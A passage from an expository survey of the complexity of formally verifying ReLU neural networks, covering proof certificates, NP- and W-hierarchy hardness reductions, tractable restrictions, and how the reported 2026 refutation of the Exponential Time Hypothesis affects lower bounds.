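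| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

Over all six benchmarks, the proofs shrank by 37% to 82%. With 16 GB of memory, the original version of Marabou ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu cases. When it deleted only the lemmas that no contradiction depended on, it no longer ran out of memory, although 29 cases then reached the five-hour time limit. The number of completed safety proofs rose from 82 to 107.

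Another approach is to prove safety for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. One proves that the smaller network is safe, and the other proves that its possible outputs include every output of the original.

Elboher and colleagues simplify a network by removing neurons with similar ranges and using an interval to account for their combined effect. In one example, two of three neurons always output 0 and the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights into the next layer are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The simplified network drops all three and allows any contribution in that interval. If this creates a violation that the original network does not have, the method restores some detail and tries again. They expected smaller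 proofs but had not yet implemented the method, so they reported no proof sizes or times.

Other work has focused on making proofs readable by independent software. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT. The resulting verifier, also called PICID, finds which splits caused the contradiction at a leaf, then avoids every other branch that contains the same combination of splits. It writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that already had an independent checker with exact arithmetic.

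Using 16 processor cores, PICID proved safety in 110 of the 180 ACAS Xu cases. The checker fully confirmed 98 of these proofs, found a gap in one, and ran out of time or memory on 11. Finding a proof took 618 seconds on average, and checking one on a single core took 1,014 seconds. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier with a less detailed proof format, reported safety in 135 cases, in 76 seconds on average. It produced proofs for 80 of them, and its own checker confirmed 58, with an average checking time of 2,816 seconds.

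Checking a proof of safety can take longer than the search that produced it. The checking time is only guaranteed to be polynomial in the length of the proof, and a proof can be very long or leave much of the work to the checker. The checks are still useful. On one control-system benchmark, PICID wrongly reported that an unsafe network was safe, but the researchers could see from the gaps marked in its proof where the mistake could have occurred.

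### Convincing a checker through questions

All of these certificates are fixed strings. If a checker can instead ask a powerful prover randomly chosen questions, a short exchange is enough to establish safety. In 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published a protocol that works for every problem in coNP. Shamir extended it to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

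To apply the protocol to a network, first translate the violation problem into a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. The network is safe exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Next, turn each clause into a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For (a or b or not c), this is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c.

The product P of these polynomials is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the values of P over all 2ⁿ assignments add up to 0. The checker cannot compute this sum directly, so it proceeds as follows, working with remainders modulo a prime number larger than 2ⁿ:

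- The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up P over all values of the others, and sends the resulting polynomial p. It has one variable and degree at most m, so it is short.
- The checker tests whether p(0) + p(1) = 0. It then picks a random number r, sets the first variable to r, and asks the prover to show that the remaining sum is p(r).
- They repeat this for each variable. At the end every variable has a value, and the checker computes P itself.

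If the formula is satisfiable, the true sum is not 0, so the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first test. Two different polynomials of degree m agree on at most m values, so a random r almost certainly leaves the prover with another false statement to prove. The checker can test the last statement itself. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, a dishonest prover succeeds with probability below 10⁻²⁵.

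The protocol is consistent with the limit on written proofs because it uses randomness and allows a tiny chance of error. Its practical drawbacks are that the prover must compute sums with exponentially many terms, and that a record of the exchange would not convince anyone else, since a prover who knew the random numbers in advance could have faked it.

### Training a robust network is harder still

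In the safety problem, the network is fixed. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) also considers the person who trains it. An attacker asks whether some small change to an input alters the network's decision, which is a violation problem in NP. The trainer's problem is whether some choice of weights makes the decision correct for every small change. A proposed set of weights is not a quickly checkable certificate, because checking it means solving a safety problem.

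Marro and Lombardi proved that the trainer's problem is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems where one must decide whether some choice works against every response. This class contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than either. The result holds even if the network has to be robust around only one training example.

They also found that once the network is in use, the defender can have the easier problem instead. A defender can search for violations around each new input before trusting the network's decision on it. This search is NP-hard, but the attacker then has to find an input that gets past it, which is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

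## Do small or simple networks escape the hardness?

The maximum-cut network g_G has one hidden layer, one output, no biases and weights of −1, 0 and 1, and each of its ReLUs depends on only two inputs. The violation problem is therefore NP-hard even under all these restrictions together. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange still listed the combination of one hidden layer and two inputs per ReLU as an open case. g_G still needs one input for each vertex of the graph and a box that bounds those inputs, so there are other restrictions to try.

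### Shallow networks with few weights

The repaired 3-SAT reduction has a separate output for every variable. Sälzer and Lange compressed it into one hidden layer and one output. For the clause (a or b or not c), their network computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, c − a − b),

and a violation is an input in the box with y = 1.5. As in the bool gadget, each absolute value reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 or 1, and the last term can only lower the total. So y reaches 1.5 only at an assignment that satisfies the clause. It is 1.5 at (0, 1, 1), 0.5 at (0, 0, 1) and 0 at (½, ½, ½). Each further clause subtracts one more ReLU.

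They also limited the weights and biases to three values, −c, 0 and d, for any positive c and d. Here the numbers 1/c and −d/c² stand for true and false, because they are the only zeros of

d − c·max(0, dx) − c·max(0, −cx).

For c = 2 and d = 3, these are ½ and −¾. The construction has eight layers and many outputs. If c = d and the input condition may link several variables, the value 0 is also unnecessary, because two copies of a signal cancel when they have opposite weights. So rounding a network's weights to a few values does not by itself make verification easy.

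The problem also remains NP-hard when each ReLU takes a single input, but only because the network can have many outputs, one for each clause. The restriction makes the problem easier for a network with one hidden layer, one output and inputs restricted to a box. The output is then a sum of functions of one variable each, and we can maximise them separately.

Some of these constructions contain neurons that pass on a value unchanged. Bollig replaces each such neuron with two ReLUs, as in the network that computes the larger of two numbers, so hardness also holds when every hidden neuron is a ReLU.

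### Networks without an input region

Without the box, g_G has no maximum, so one might suspect that the region causes the difficulty. Froese and colleagues ruled this out by asking whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases has a positive output anywhere at all. Their network gives each edge of a graph a whole-number weight, which may be negative, and computes

φ(x) = the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges {i, j}.

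When every input is 0 or 1, φ(x) is the total weight of the edges that the corresponding cut separates. Deciding whether some cut has positive total weight is NP-complete.

Negative weights make φ non-convex, so the earlier argument about moving each input to 0 or 1 no longer works, but sorting the inputs does. For example, in a triangle with w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = −1 and w₁₃ = −3, the value of φ at (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.1. In increasing order, the inputs are x₁, x₃, x₂, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.4. The first gap separates vertex 1 from the others, a cut of weight 2 − 3 = −1. The second separates vertex 2 from the others, a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying each gap by the weight of its cut and adding the results also gives φ, since 0.3 · (−1) + 0.4 · 1 = 0.1. φ is always such a sum, so it can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

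Multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies φ by the same number, so its sign doesn't change. If a positive output exists, one therefore exists arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can move the origin to any other point. Proving an upper bound on the output is therefore coNP-hard for every fixed region that contains some small ball, however simple the region is.

The positivity problem is also equivalent to a problem in geometry. A zonotope is a shape formed by adding line segments, such as a cube or a hexagon with parallel opposite sides. The ReLUs with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights another, and the network has a positive output for some input exactly when the first is not contained in the second. Kulmburg and Althoff had already shown in 2021 that deciding containment is coNP-hard.

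### Injectivity of a single layer

Injectivity, a different kind of property, requires that no two inputs give the same output. It matters for applications that need to recover the input from the output. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for a single ReLU layer in which each ReLU reads at most two inputs.

Their layer has one ReLU of the form max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) for each arrow of a directed graph, and one input fixed at 0. Suppose that three arrows form a loop, which gives the outputs

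max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃), max(0, x₃ − x₁),

with x₃ = 0. The inputs (2, −1) and (1, −2) for x₁ and x₂ both give (3, 0, 0), so the layer is not injective. At these points only the first ReLU is active. It determines the difference between x₁ and x₂, but both can move together relative to x₃ without changing the output. If we add the three reverse arrows, every difference activates one of the six ReLUs, and the layer becomes injective.

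In general, the layer is injective exactly when the active arrows connect all the vertices for every strict ordering of the inputs. There are exponentially many orderings, but any one that leaves the vertices disconnected is a short certificate that the layer is not injective.

### One input and many layers

All the networks discussed so far have many inputs. With a single input and one hidden layer of m ReLUs, the graph of the output is a line with at most m bends, so a computer can check each straight piece.

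Additional layers can multiply the number of linear pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each layer that applies this function doubles the number of pieces, so 30 layers of two ReLUs each produce more than a billion pieces.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved in *Additive Models Explained* that the violation problem is NP-hard for networks with one input and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that four neurons per layer are enough to make the problem hard if the number of layers can grow.

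The reduction packs a whole truth assignment into the digits of one number. It writes the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment in which a is false and b and c are true becomes

3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 53/64.

Binary digits would not work. The leading binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump. In base 4, valid numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The function

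1 + 8·max(0, x − ½) − 8·max(0, x − ¾)

equals 1 on the first interval and 3 on the second, and it changes gradually in between. After reading a digit, the network multiplies x by 4 and subtracts the digit, which brings the next one to the front. It also puts the old digit back at the end, so that x is intact for the next clause. A second number records whether the digits read so far satisfy the clause.

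The verifier must still consider inputs between the valid encodings. To exclude them, the network repeatedly applies a function F, where F(x) is 4x − 1 for x from ¼ to ½, 4x − 3 for x from ¾ to 1, and 1 everywhere else. Starting from 53/64, three applications give 5/16, 1/4 and 0. Starting from ½, every application gives 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly at the 2ⁿ valid encodings. These points form a fractal pattern, which explains the paper's title.

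But F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network has to replace each jump with a steep ramp of width ε. The ramps create false zeros close to shorter encodings such as ¼, which has one digit instead of three. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits with 1s, so these inputs also correspond to truth assignments. Later layers can greatly amplify small errors, so ε must be small enough to compensate. With three variables and one clause, the paper sets ε to 4⁻¹⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For larger formulas ε shrinks exponentially, but writing it down takes only polynomially many digits.

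The final output adds the result of applying F repeatedly to the number of unsatisfied clauses. It is 0 on some input if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ on every input if not. The violation problem is therefore NP-complete at width 4, meaning four neurons per hidden layer.

The proof relies on exact arithmetic. An input for 100 variables has 200 binary digits, while a standard double-precision number holds 53.

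At width 1, the problem is easy because the output never changes direction, so its values at the two ends of the interval give its full range. At width 3, it is NP-complete if only valid encodings count as inputs. If every input between 0 and 1 counts, the problem's complexity is still open for widths 2 and 3.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves hardness at width 4 by a more general method, for networks with four inputs, where the input region can be any convex region described by linear inequalities. Its network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and encodes the machine's memory in the same base-4 digits. For any problem in NP, the machine can be chosen to check certificates. The input region then includes every possible certificate, and a violation is a certificate that the machine accepts.

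The fourth number becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to 0. The violation condition requires it to be 0 at the end, so a run that reads an invalid digit cannot count as a violation. This check is needed because no network could first convert arbitrary inputs into valid encodings, since every continuous map from a convex region to the set of encodings is constant.

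### Restrictions that make verification tractable

Limiting the number of ReLUs always avoids the hardness, because a verifier can then try every activation pattern. This takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed, as Sälzer and Lange note, or if it grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's description length.

Fixing both the number of inputs, d, and the number of hidden layers, L, also suffices to escape the hardness. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns. Within each region, the second layer also switches along straight lines, so two layers of 100 ReLUs create at most 5,051², or about 25.5 million, regions. In general, L layers of m ReLUs each create at most m^(dL) regions, times a constant that depends on d and L. A computer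 can find these regions by adding one ReLU at a time and discarding impossible cases, then solve a linear program for each region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies whether d has to appear in the exponent.

Some architectures make certain properties easy to prove with any number of inputs. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first hidden layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. A linear program can find the output's minimum over a box by replacing each y = max(0, z) with the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so proving that the output never falls below a threshold takes polynomial time. Proving that the output never exceeds a threshold is still coNP-complete, because g_G is input-convex.

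A two-level lattice network computes the largest of several minima, each taken over a group of affine functions. Its output exceeds a threshold only if every function in some group does, so one linear program per group is enough to prove an upper bound. Proving a lower bound is hard. For example, we can turn the clause (a or b or not c) into min(1 − a, 1 − b, c), do the same for the other clauses, and take the maximum. The result falls below ½ somewhere in the input box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the number of inputs is fixed, proving a lower bound also takes polynomial time, because the flat boundaries where the affine functions cross the threshold divide the input space into only polynomially many regions.

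An additive network applies a separate network to each input and adds the results. Bassan and colleagues show that checking whether its decision can change takes polynomial time if each input has a fixed number of possible values, since one can try all the values of each input separately. With continuous inputs the problem is NP-complete, because checking even a single deep component can be hard.

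In the table, the complexity refers to the violation problem unless it names another.

| Restriction | Complexity | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Weights and biases −c, 0 and d only | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, no input region | Positivity: NP-complete | Froese and colleagues |
| Single ReLU layer | Injectivity: coNP-complete | Froese and colleagues |
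| One input, width 4, any depth | NP-complete | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| Four inputs, width 4, any depth | NP-complete | *Iterated Narrow Networks* |
| One input, width 1 | Polynomial | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| Fixed number of ReLUs | Polynomial | Sälzer and Lange |
| Fixed numbers of inputs and hidden layers | Polynomial | Number of regions |
| Input-convex | Lower bounds: polynomial; upper bounds: coNP-complete | Linear programming; maximum cut |
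| Two-level lattice | Upper bounds: polynomial; lower bounds: coNP-complete | Linear programming; 3-SAT |

Every hard case in the table leaves either the number of inputs or the number of layers unlimited. A shallow network can receive the variables of a formula through separate inputs, and a deep one can extract them one at a time from the digits of a single input. Limiting only the number of inputs or only the number of layers therefore does not remove the hardness.

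## How fast does the cost grow with the number of inputs?

If the number of inputs and hidden layers is fixed, a verifier can list all of a network's linear regions in polynomial time. But the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of inputs, so the method is impractical for more than a handful. Strong evidence suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth entirely. The most precise version of that evidence relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was disproved in October 2026.

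### Listing the regions

The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time. For each region found so far, it stores the region's defining inequalities and the affine map the network computes there. The ReLUs of the next layer switch on or off along flat boundaries, which cut the region into pieces. The algorithm uses linear programs to discard pieces with no volume, then updates the affine map on the remaining pieces. After the last layer, it solves one more linear program for each region and output condition.

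In d dimensions, m flat boundaries create at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m boundaries. For fixed d, this sum grows like mᵈ. Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most this factor, so L hidden layers give the bound of about m^(dL) from the previous section. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* counts the output as a layer too, so there the exponent is (ℓ − 1)d for a network with ℓ layers.

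The table shows the bound for one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and the time a computer would need if it could check a million regions per second.

| Inputs | Maximum number of regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166,751 | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 79 million | 79 seconds |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7 months |
| 20 | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 22 million years |
| 784 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A network that takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With 100 ReLUs in the layer, the estimate mᵈ is 10¹⁵⁶⁸, which is far too high, because 100 ReLUs have only 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, activation patterns. When the layer has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, every pattern can occur, so listing regions saves no work over trying all patterns.

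A network with few inputs has far fewer regions than activation patterns, but there may still be too many to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, have at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Marabou's proof trees for these networks were far smaller than either number, because a verifier can often settle many regions at once. The region count bounds the worst case for only one method, so it does not show whether another method could always do better.

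### Can the number of inputs leave the exponent?

A running time of 2ᵈ · N², where N is the length of the network's description, also grows exponentially with d, but it is much shorter than Nᵈ. For d = 10 and N = 1,000, 2ᵈ · N² is about a billion, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c must not depend on d. FPT is the class of all such problems.

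Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. In the vertex cover problem, we look for k vertices that together touch every edge. If an edge is still untouched, we must choose one of its two ends, so we try both. We can make at most k choices, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases, each taking polynomial time, which puts vertex cover in FPT. For the clique problem, the obvious method tries every group of k vertices, which takes about nᵏ time on a graph with n vertices. Faster methods still have exponents proportional to k.

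The standard assumption of the field is that clique is not in FPT. This is usually written FPT ≠ W[1], where W[1] is the class of problems that reduce to clique with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* points out that P ≠ NP is too weak to use instead. Even if P ≠ NP, clique might have an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · n² time.

W[1] is the lowest level of the W-hierarchy, which is defined using a problem about circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Given a circuit and a number k, the problem is to decide whether setting exactly k inputs to true can make the output true. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this one for circuits of some fixed depth in which every path from an input to the output has at most t gates with more than two inputs.

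For clique, one large "and" gate is enough. It checks that at least one vertex is unchosen in every pair not joined by an edge. A related problem is to find k users of a social network such that everyone else is a friend of at least one of them. This takes two levels of large gates. An "or" gate for each person checks whether that person or any of their friends is chosen, and an "and" gate combines the results. Researchers believe each level of the hierarchy is strictly harder than the one below.

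### A network with one input per clique member

The positivity problem is to decide whether a network has a positive output on at least one input. In a 2026 conference paper, Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla proved that this problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d for networks with one hidden layer. In an extended version that September, they proved that it is W[L]-hard for networks with L hidden layers. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm solves the problem in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where N is the size of the network's encoding and c is a constant, even for one hidden layer.

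NP-hardness was already known in that case, but the earlier reduction used one input for every vertex of a graph. Large graphs therefore produced networks with many inputs, and the reduction didn't show whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify. The new reduction needs only one input for each member of the clique.

It starts from a version of the clique problem in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. This version is just as hard, because we can turn any graph into a coloured one by making k copies of each vertex, one in each colour.

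Suppose that there are three colours and six vertices, which we label with numbers:

- red: 1 and 2
- green: 4 and 8
- blue: 13 and 21

The edges are 1–8, 1–13, 8–13, 2–4 and 2–21. The network has one input for each colour, and its output is the sum of six terms between 0 and 1.

Three of the terms each check a single input. The red term is 1 when the red input is exactly 1 or 2, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 from either label. The green and blue terms work the same way. The other three terms each check the sum of a pair of inputs. The red–green term is 1 when the sum is 9 (for the edge 1–8) or 6 (for the edge 2–4), and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4 from either value.

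| Input (red, green, blue) | Colour terms | Red–green | Red–blue | Green–blue | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 21) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (1.5, 8, 13) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The vertices in the first row form a clique. Those in the second row do not, because the edge between 4 and 21 is missing. The property is that the output never exceeds 5. It fails exactly when the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour.

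The labels form a Sidon set, which means no two pairs have the same sum. The labels 1 to 6 would not work because the pairs 1–4 and 2–3 both add up to 5, so the network could treat one pair as the other.

Inputs between the labels cannot cause a false violation. An output above 5 requires all six terms to be positive, which means each input is within 1/8 of a label. The sum of two inputs is therefore within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. The term for that pair can be positive only if the two labels belong to an edge, because all the sums are whole numbers and the spikes around them do not overlap.

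Each spike takes three ReLUs, so this network has 33. In general, a graph with V vertices and E edges gives a network with k inputs and 3(V + E) ReLUs in one hidden layer. Adding a constant to the output turns the property into the positivity problem, and adding one input makes it possible to remove all the biases.

With more hidden layers, the network can evaluate a circuit. The k inputs name the variables that are set to true, and the first hidden layer decodes them. Each further hidden layer evaluates one level of large gates, and the output layer evaluates the last level. For example, if s is the sum of several values between 0 and 1, then

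max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

acts as a large "or" gate, because it is positive exactly when at least one of the values is. This is how each additional hidden layer raises the hardness by one level of the W-hierarchy.

The exponent in the running time must also depend on the number of layers. Even with a single input, positivity parameterized by the number of layers is hard for every level W[t].

Some properties are easier to decide, such as whether a network with one hidden layer is injective. With d inputs, this takes about (d + 1)ᵈ time multiplied by a polynomial, so the problem is in FPT, although it is coNP-complete when d is unlimited. For ten inputs, the first factor is about 26 billion, however large the network is. With a second hidden layer, deciding whether a network is non-injective becomes W[1]-hard.

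### The bound that relied on ETH

W[1]-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that takes N^√d time, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that would lower the exponent from around 100 to 10. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) seemed to rule out even this improvement.

The argument starts with a 3-SAT formula that has n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n. We divide the clauses into k groups and, for each group, create one vertex for every assignment to the group's variables that satisfies its clauses. We join two vertices from different groups if their assignments agree on all the variables the groups share. A clique with one vertex from each group then corresponds to an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

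The graph has about 2^(cn/k) vertices for some constant c. If we could find cliques in V^√k time, where V is the number of vertices, we could solve 3-SAT in about

(2^(cn/k))^√k = 2^(cn/√k)

time. Letting k grow slowly with n would make this less than exponential, which ETH forbids. The same reasoning excludes every running time of the form f(k) · V^o(k), where o(k) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than k.

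Since the network has about as many inputs as the clique has members, ETH also ruled out a running time of f(d) · N^o(d) for the positivity problem. Listing regions takes N^O(d) time when the number of layers is fixed, so *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes this method as essentially optimal under ETH. The paper's extended version is dated 3 September 2026, less than two months before ETH was disproved.

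### How the new 3-SAT algorithms work

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic independently found another. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables in

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

time. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small formula, (a or b) and (b or c).

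We first turn the clauses into polynomials and multiply them, as in the interactive protocol described earlier. Summing the product over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is 5.

If the two clauses had no variable in common, we could count the solutions of each separately and multiply. The method therefore introduces a number T and replaces b in the second clause by

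(1 − T)b + Tc.

The total over all assignments becomes 5 − 2T, which equals the original count at T = 0. At T = 1 the second clause contains only c, so the two clauses share no variables and can be counted separately. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total is linear in T, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 determine its value at T = 0, which is 3 + 2 = 5.

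Large formulas lead to polynomials of higher degree, so the algorithm needs several values of T, and first and higher derivatives at each one. It also cannot separate the groups of variables completely, so it summarizes each group with a few quantities, such as the number of true variables, and tries every combination of their values. The difficult part of the proof is keeping the running time below 2ⁿ despite all this extra work. This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above, which OpenAI proved with a second method that combines tables of numbers along a network.

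### What happens with a million variables

Ignoring the unknown constant, we can work out the exponent for n = 1,000,000. With natural logarithms, log n is 13.8, its square root is 3.72, and log log n is 2.63. The exponent is therefore

1,000,000 × 2.63 / 3.72 ≈ 706,000.

For a million variables, 2^706,000 steps is far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 needed to try every assignment, but it is still a number with more than 200,000 digits. The best earlier algorithms are faster, taking 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 2^386,000. The saving over trying every assignment also grows extremely slowly. With a million times as many variables, the exponent divided by the number of variables only falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

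The actual constant makes the bound even weaker. If it were 2, the exponent for a million variables would be 1.41 million, and Dias and Lima calculate that the bound would beat trying every assignment only above about 10³² variables. With a constant of 3, the threshold is about 10¹²⁶. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof and find that, for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, it guarantees a saving only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

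Anthropic's algorithm has lower thresholds, but they are still too high to reach in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared it instead with the best earlier algorithms. Even after improving the analysis, he estimated that it is faster on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

### What the refutation changes for verification

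If ETH were refuted, the NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and W[L]-hardness proofs would still stand, because they do not use it. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting it would remove one reason to believe that clique is not in FPT, but it would not supply an FPT algorithm for clique. ETH would still imply the N^Ω(d) bound, but that implication would no longer establish the bound, because its premise would be false.

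Losing this bound does not by itself provide a faster verifier. The reductions turn formulas into networks, and a verifier would need the reverse translation. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) shows that an ordinary algorithm can simulate, in 2^O(t/√(log t)) time, any procedure that guesses a certificate and checks it in t total steps. For a network with R ReLUs, however, checking a guessed activation pattern means solving a linear program. If that takes R² steps, the simulation takes far longer than trying all 2ᴿ patterns.

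### Which assumptions could replace ETH?

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is weaker than ETH. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length s in 2^(s^(1−ε)) time, for any fixed ε > 0. For example, it excludes an exponent of s^0.99 but allows s/log s. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of s. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of s. They also proved that many lower bounds still hold under it with only a slight loss in the exponent.

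The theorem applies to any reduction from 3-SAT that does not enlarge the problem much. The repaired reduction described earlier turns n variables and m clauses into 2n + m ReLUs. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no complete verifier runs in 2^(R^0.99) time on every network with R ReLUs.

The division into groups also lets us derive a bound in terms of the number of inputs from the hypothesis. With k = √n groups, a clique algorithm that takes V^(k^0.9) time would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(c·n^0.95) time, which would contradict the hypothesis. So if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm decides positivity in N^(d^0.9) time, and the same calculation works for any exponent below 1 in place of 0.9. This bound is an inference from the two papers. It is weaker than the old bound because it does not rule out exponents such as d/log d, and it does not cover algorithms whose running time has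 an arbitrary extra factor f(d).

Assuming the k×k Clique Hypothesis would restore the original bound in full. Szeider proposed it on 30 October, four days after OpenAI's announcement. The problem is to find a clique with one vertex from each row in a graph whose vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns. There are kᵏ = 2^(k·log₂ k) ways to choose the vertices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k log k) time. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to lead to one that fast. As Molter explains, the direct translations into 3-SAT either need longer and longer clauses or introduce too many extra variables.

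Szeider showed that this hypothesis rules out f(k) · n^o(k) time for the ordinary clique problem. The reduction from clique to networks does not depend on ETH, so it applies unchanged, and the hypothesis also rules out f(d) · N^o(d) time for positivity. This last step is again an inference, since Molter reports Szeider's result for graph problems and not for neural networks.

| Assumption | Status | Running times it excludes for positivity with d inputs |
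|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open | Polynomial in N, with d unlimited |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Open | f(d) · Nᶜ |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open | N^(d^(1−ε)) (inference) |
| k×k Clique Hypothesis | Open | f(d) · N^o(d) (inference) |
| ETH | Refuted | f(d) · N^o(d), no longer established |

These assumptions deserve different degrees of confidence. The k×k Clique Hypothesis is only weeks old, and similar hypotheses have been refuted in 2026. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes a conjecture about cliques in hypergraphs, where an edge can join more than two vertices. It also lists ETH and two other hypotheses as refuted. Brunner and colleagues have already suggested fallbacks in case the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails too. The first assumes that the exponent must be at least some smaller power of the formula's length.

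*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) instead stresses the value of lower bounds that need no hypothesis. One example for verification is the bound on proof trees for separate triangles, though it applies to only one proof format.

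## Is an approximate answer easier to get?

The hardness proofs so far concern exact answers, but many users would accept an estimate, such as a number within 10% of the largest output. An algorithm approximates a quantity Q within a factor α if its answer a always satisfies a ≤ Q ≤ αa. Multiplying a by α gives an upper bound that is also within a factor α of Q, so neither bound is easier to compute than the other. For general ReLU networks, even approximation is usually NP-hard.

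### The robustness radius

Suppose that a network F has one output, that a positive output counts as a violation, and that F(x) ≤ 0. The robustness radius at x is the distance to the nearest violations:

r(x) = inf { ‖y − x‖ : F(y) > 0 }.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a network's robustness radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The radius is the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's classification, measured here by adding up the absolute changes to all inputs. For a network with 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9.

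The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of given sets that together contain all n elements. For example, any two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} cover the elements 1, 2 and 3, but no single set does. Approximating set cover within the same factor of 0.99 ln n is known to be NP-hard.

The network has one input uⱼ for each set, and x is the point where all inputs are 0. Choosing a set means raising its input to 1, so the distance from x counts the chosen sets. As in the reduction from 3-SAT, fractions cause trouble. If the network simply added up the inputs of the sets that contain each element, it would accept (½, ½, ½), which is only 1.5 away from x even though a cover needs two sets. With d sets, the network therefore computes

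tⱼ = max(0, uⱼ − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − uⱼ),

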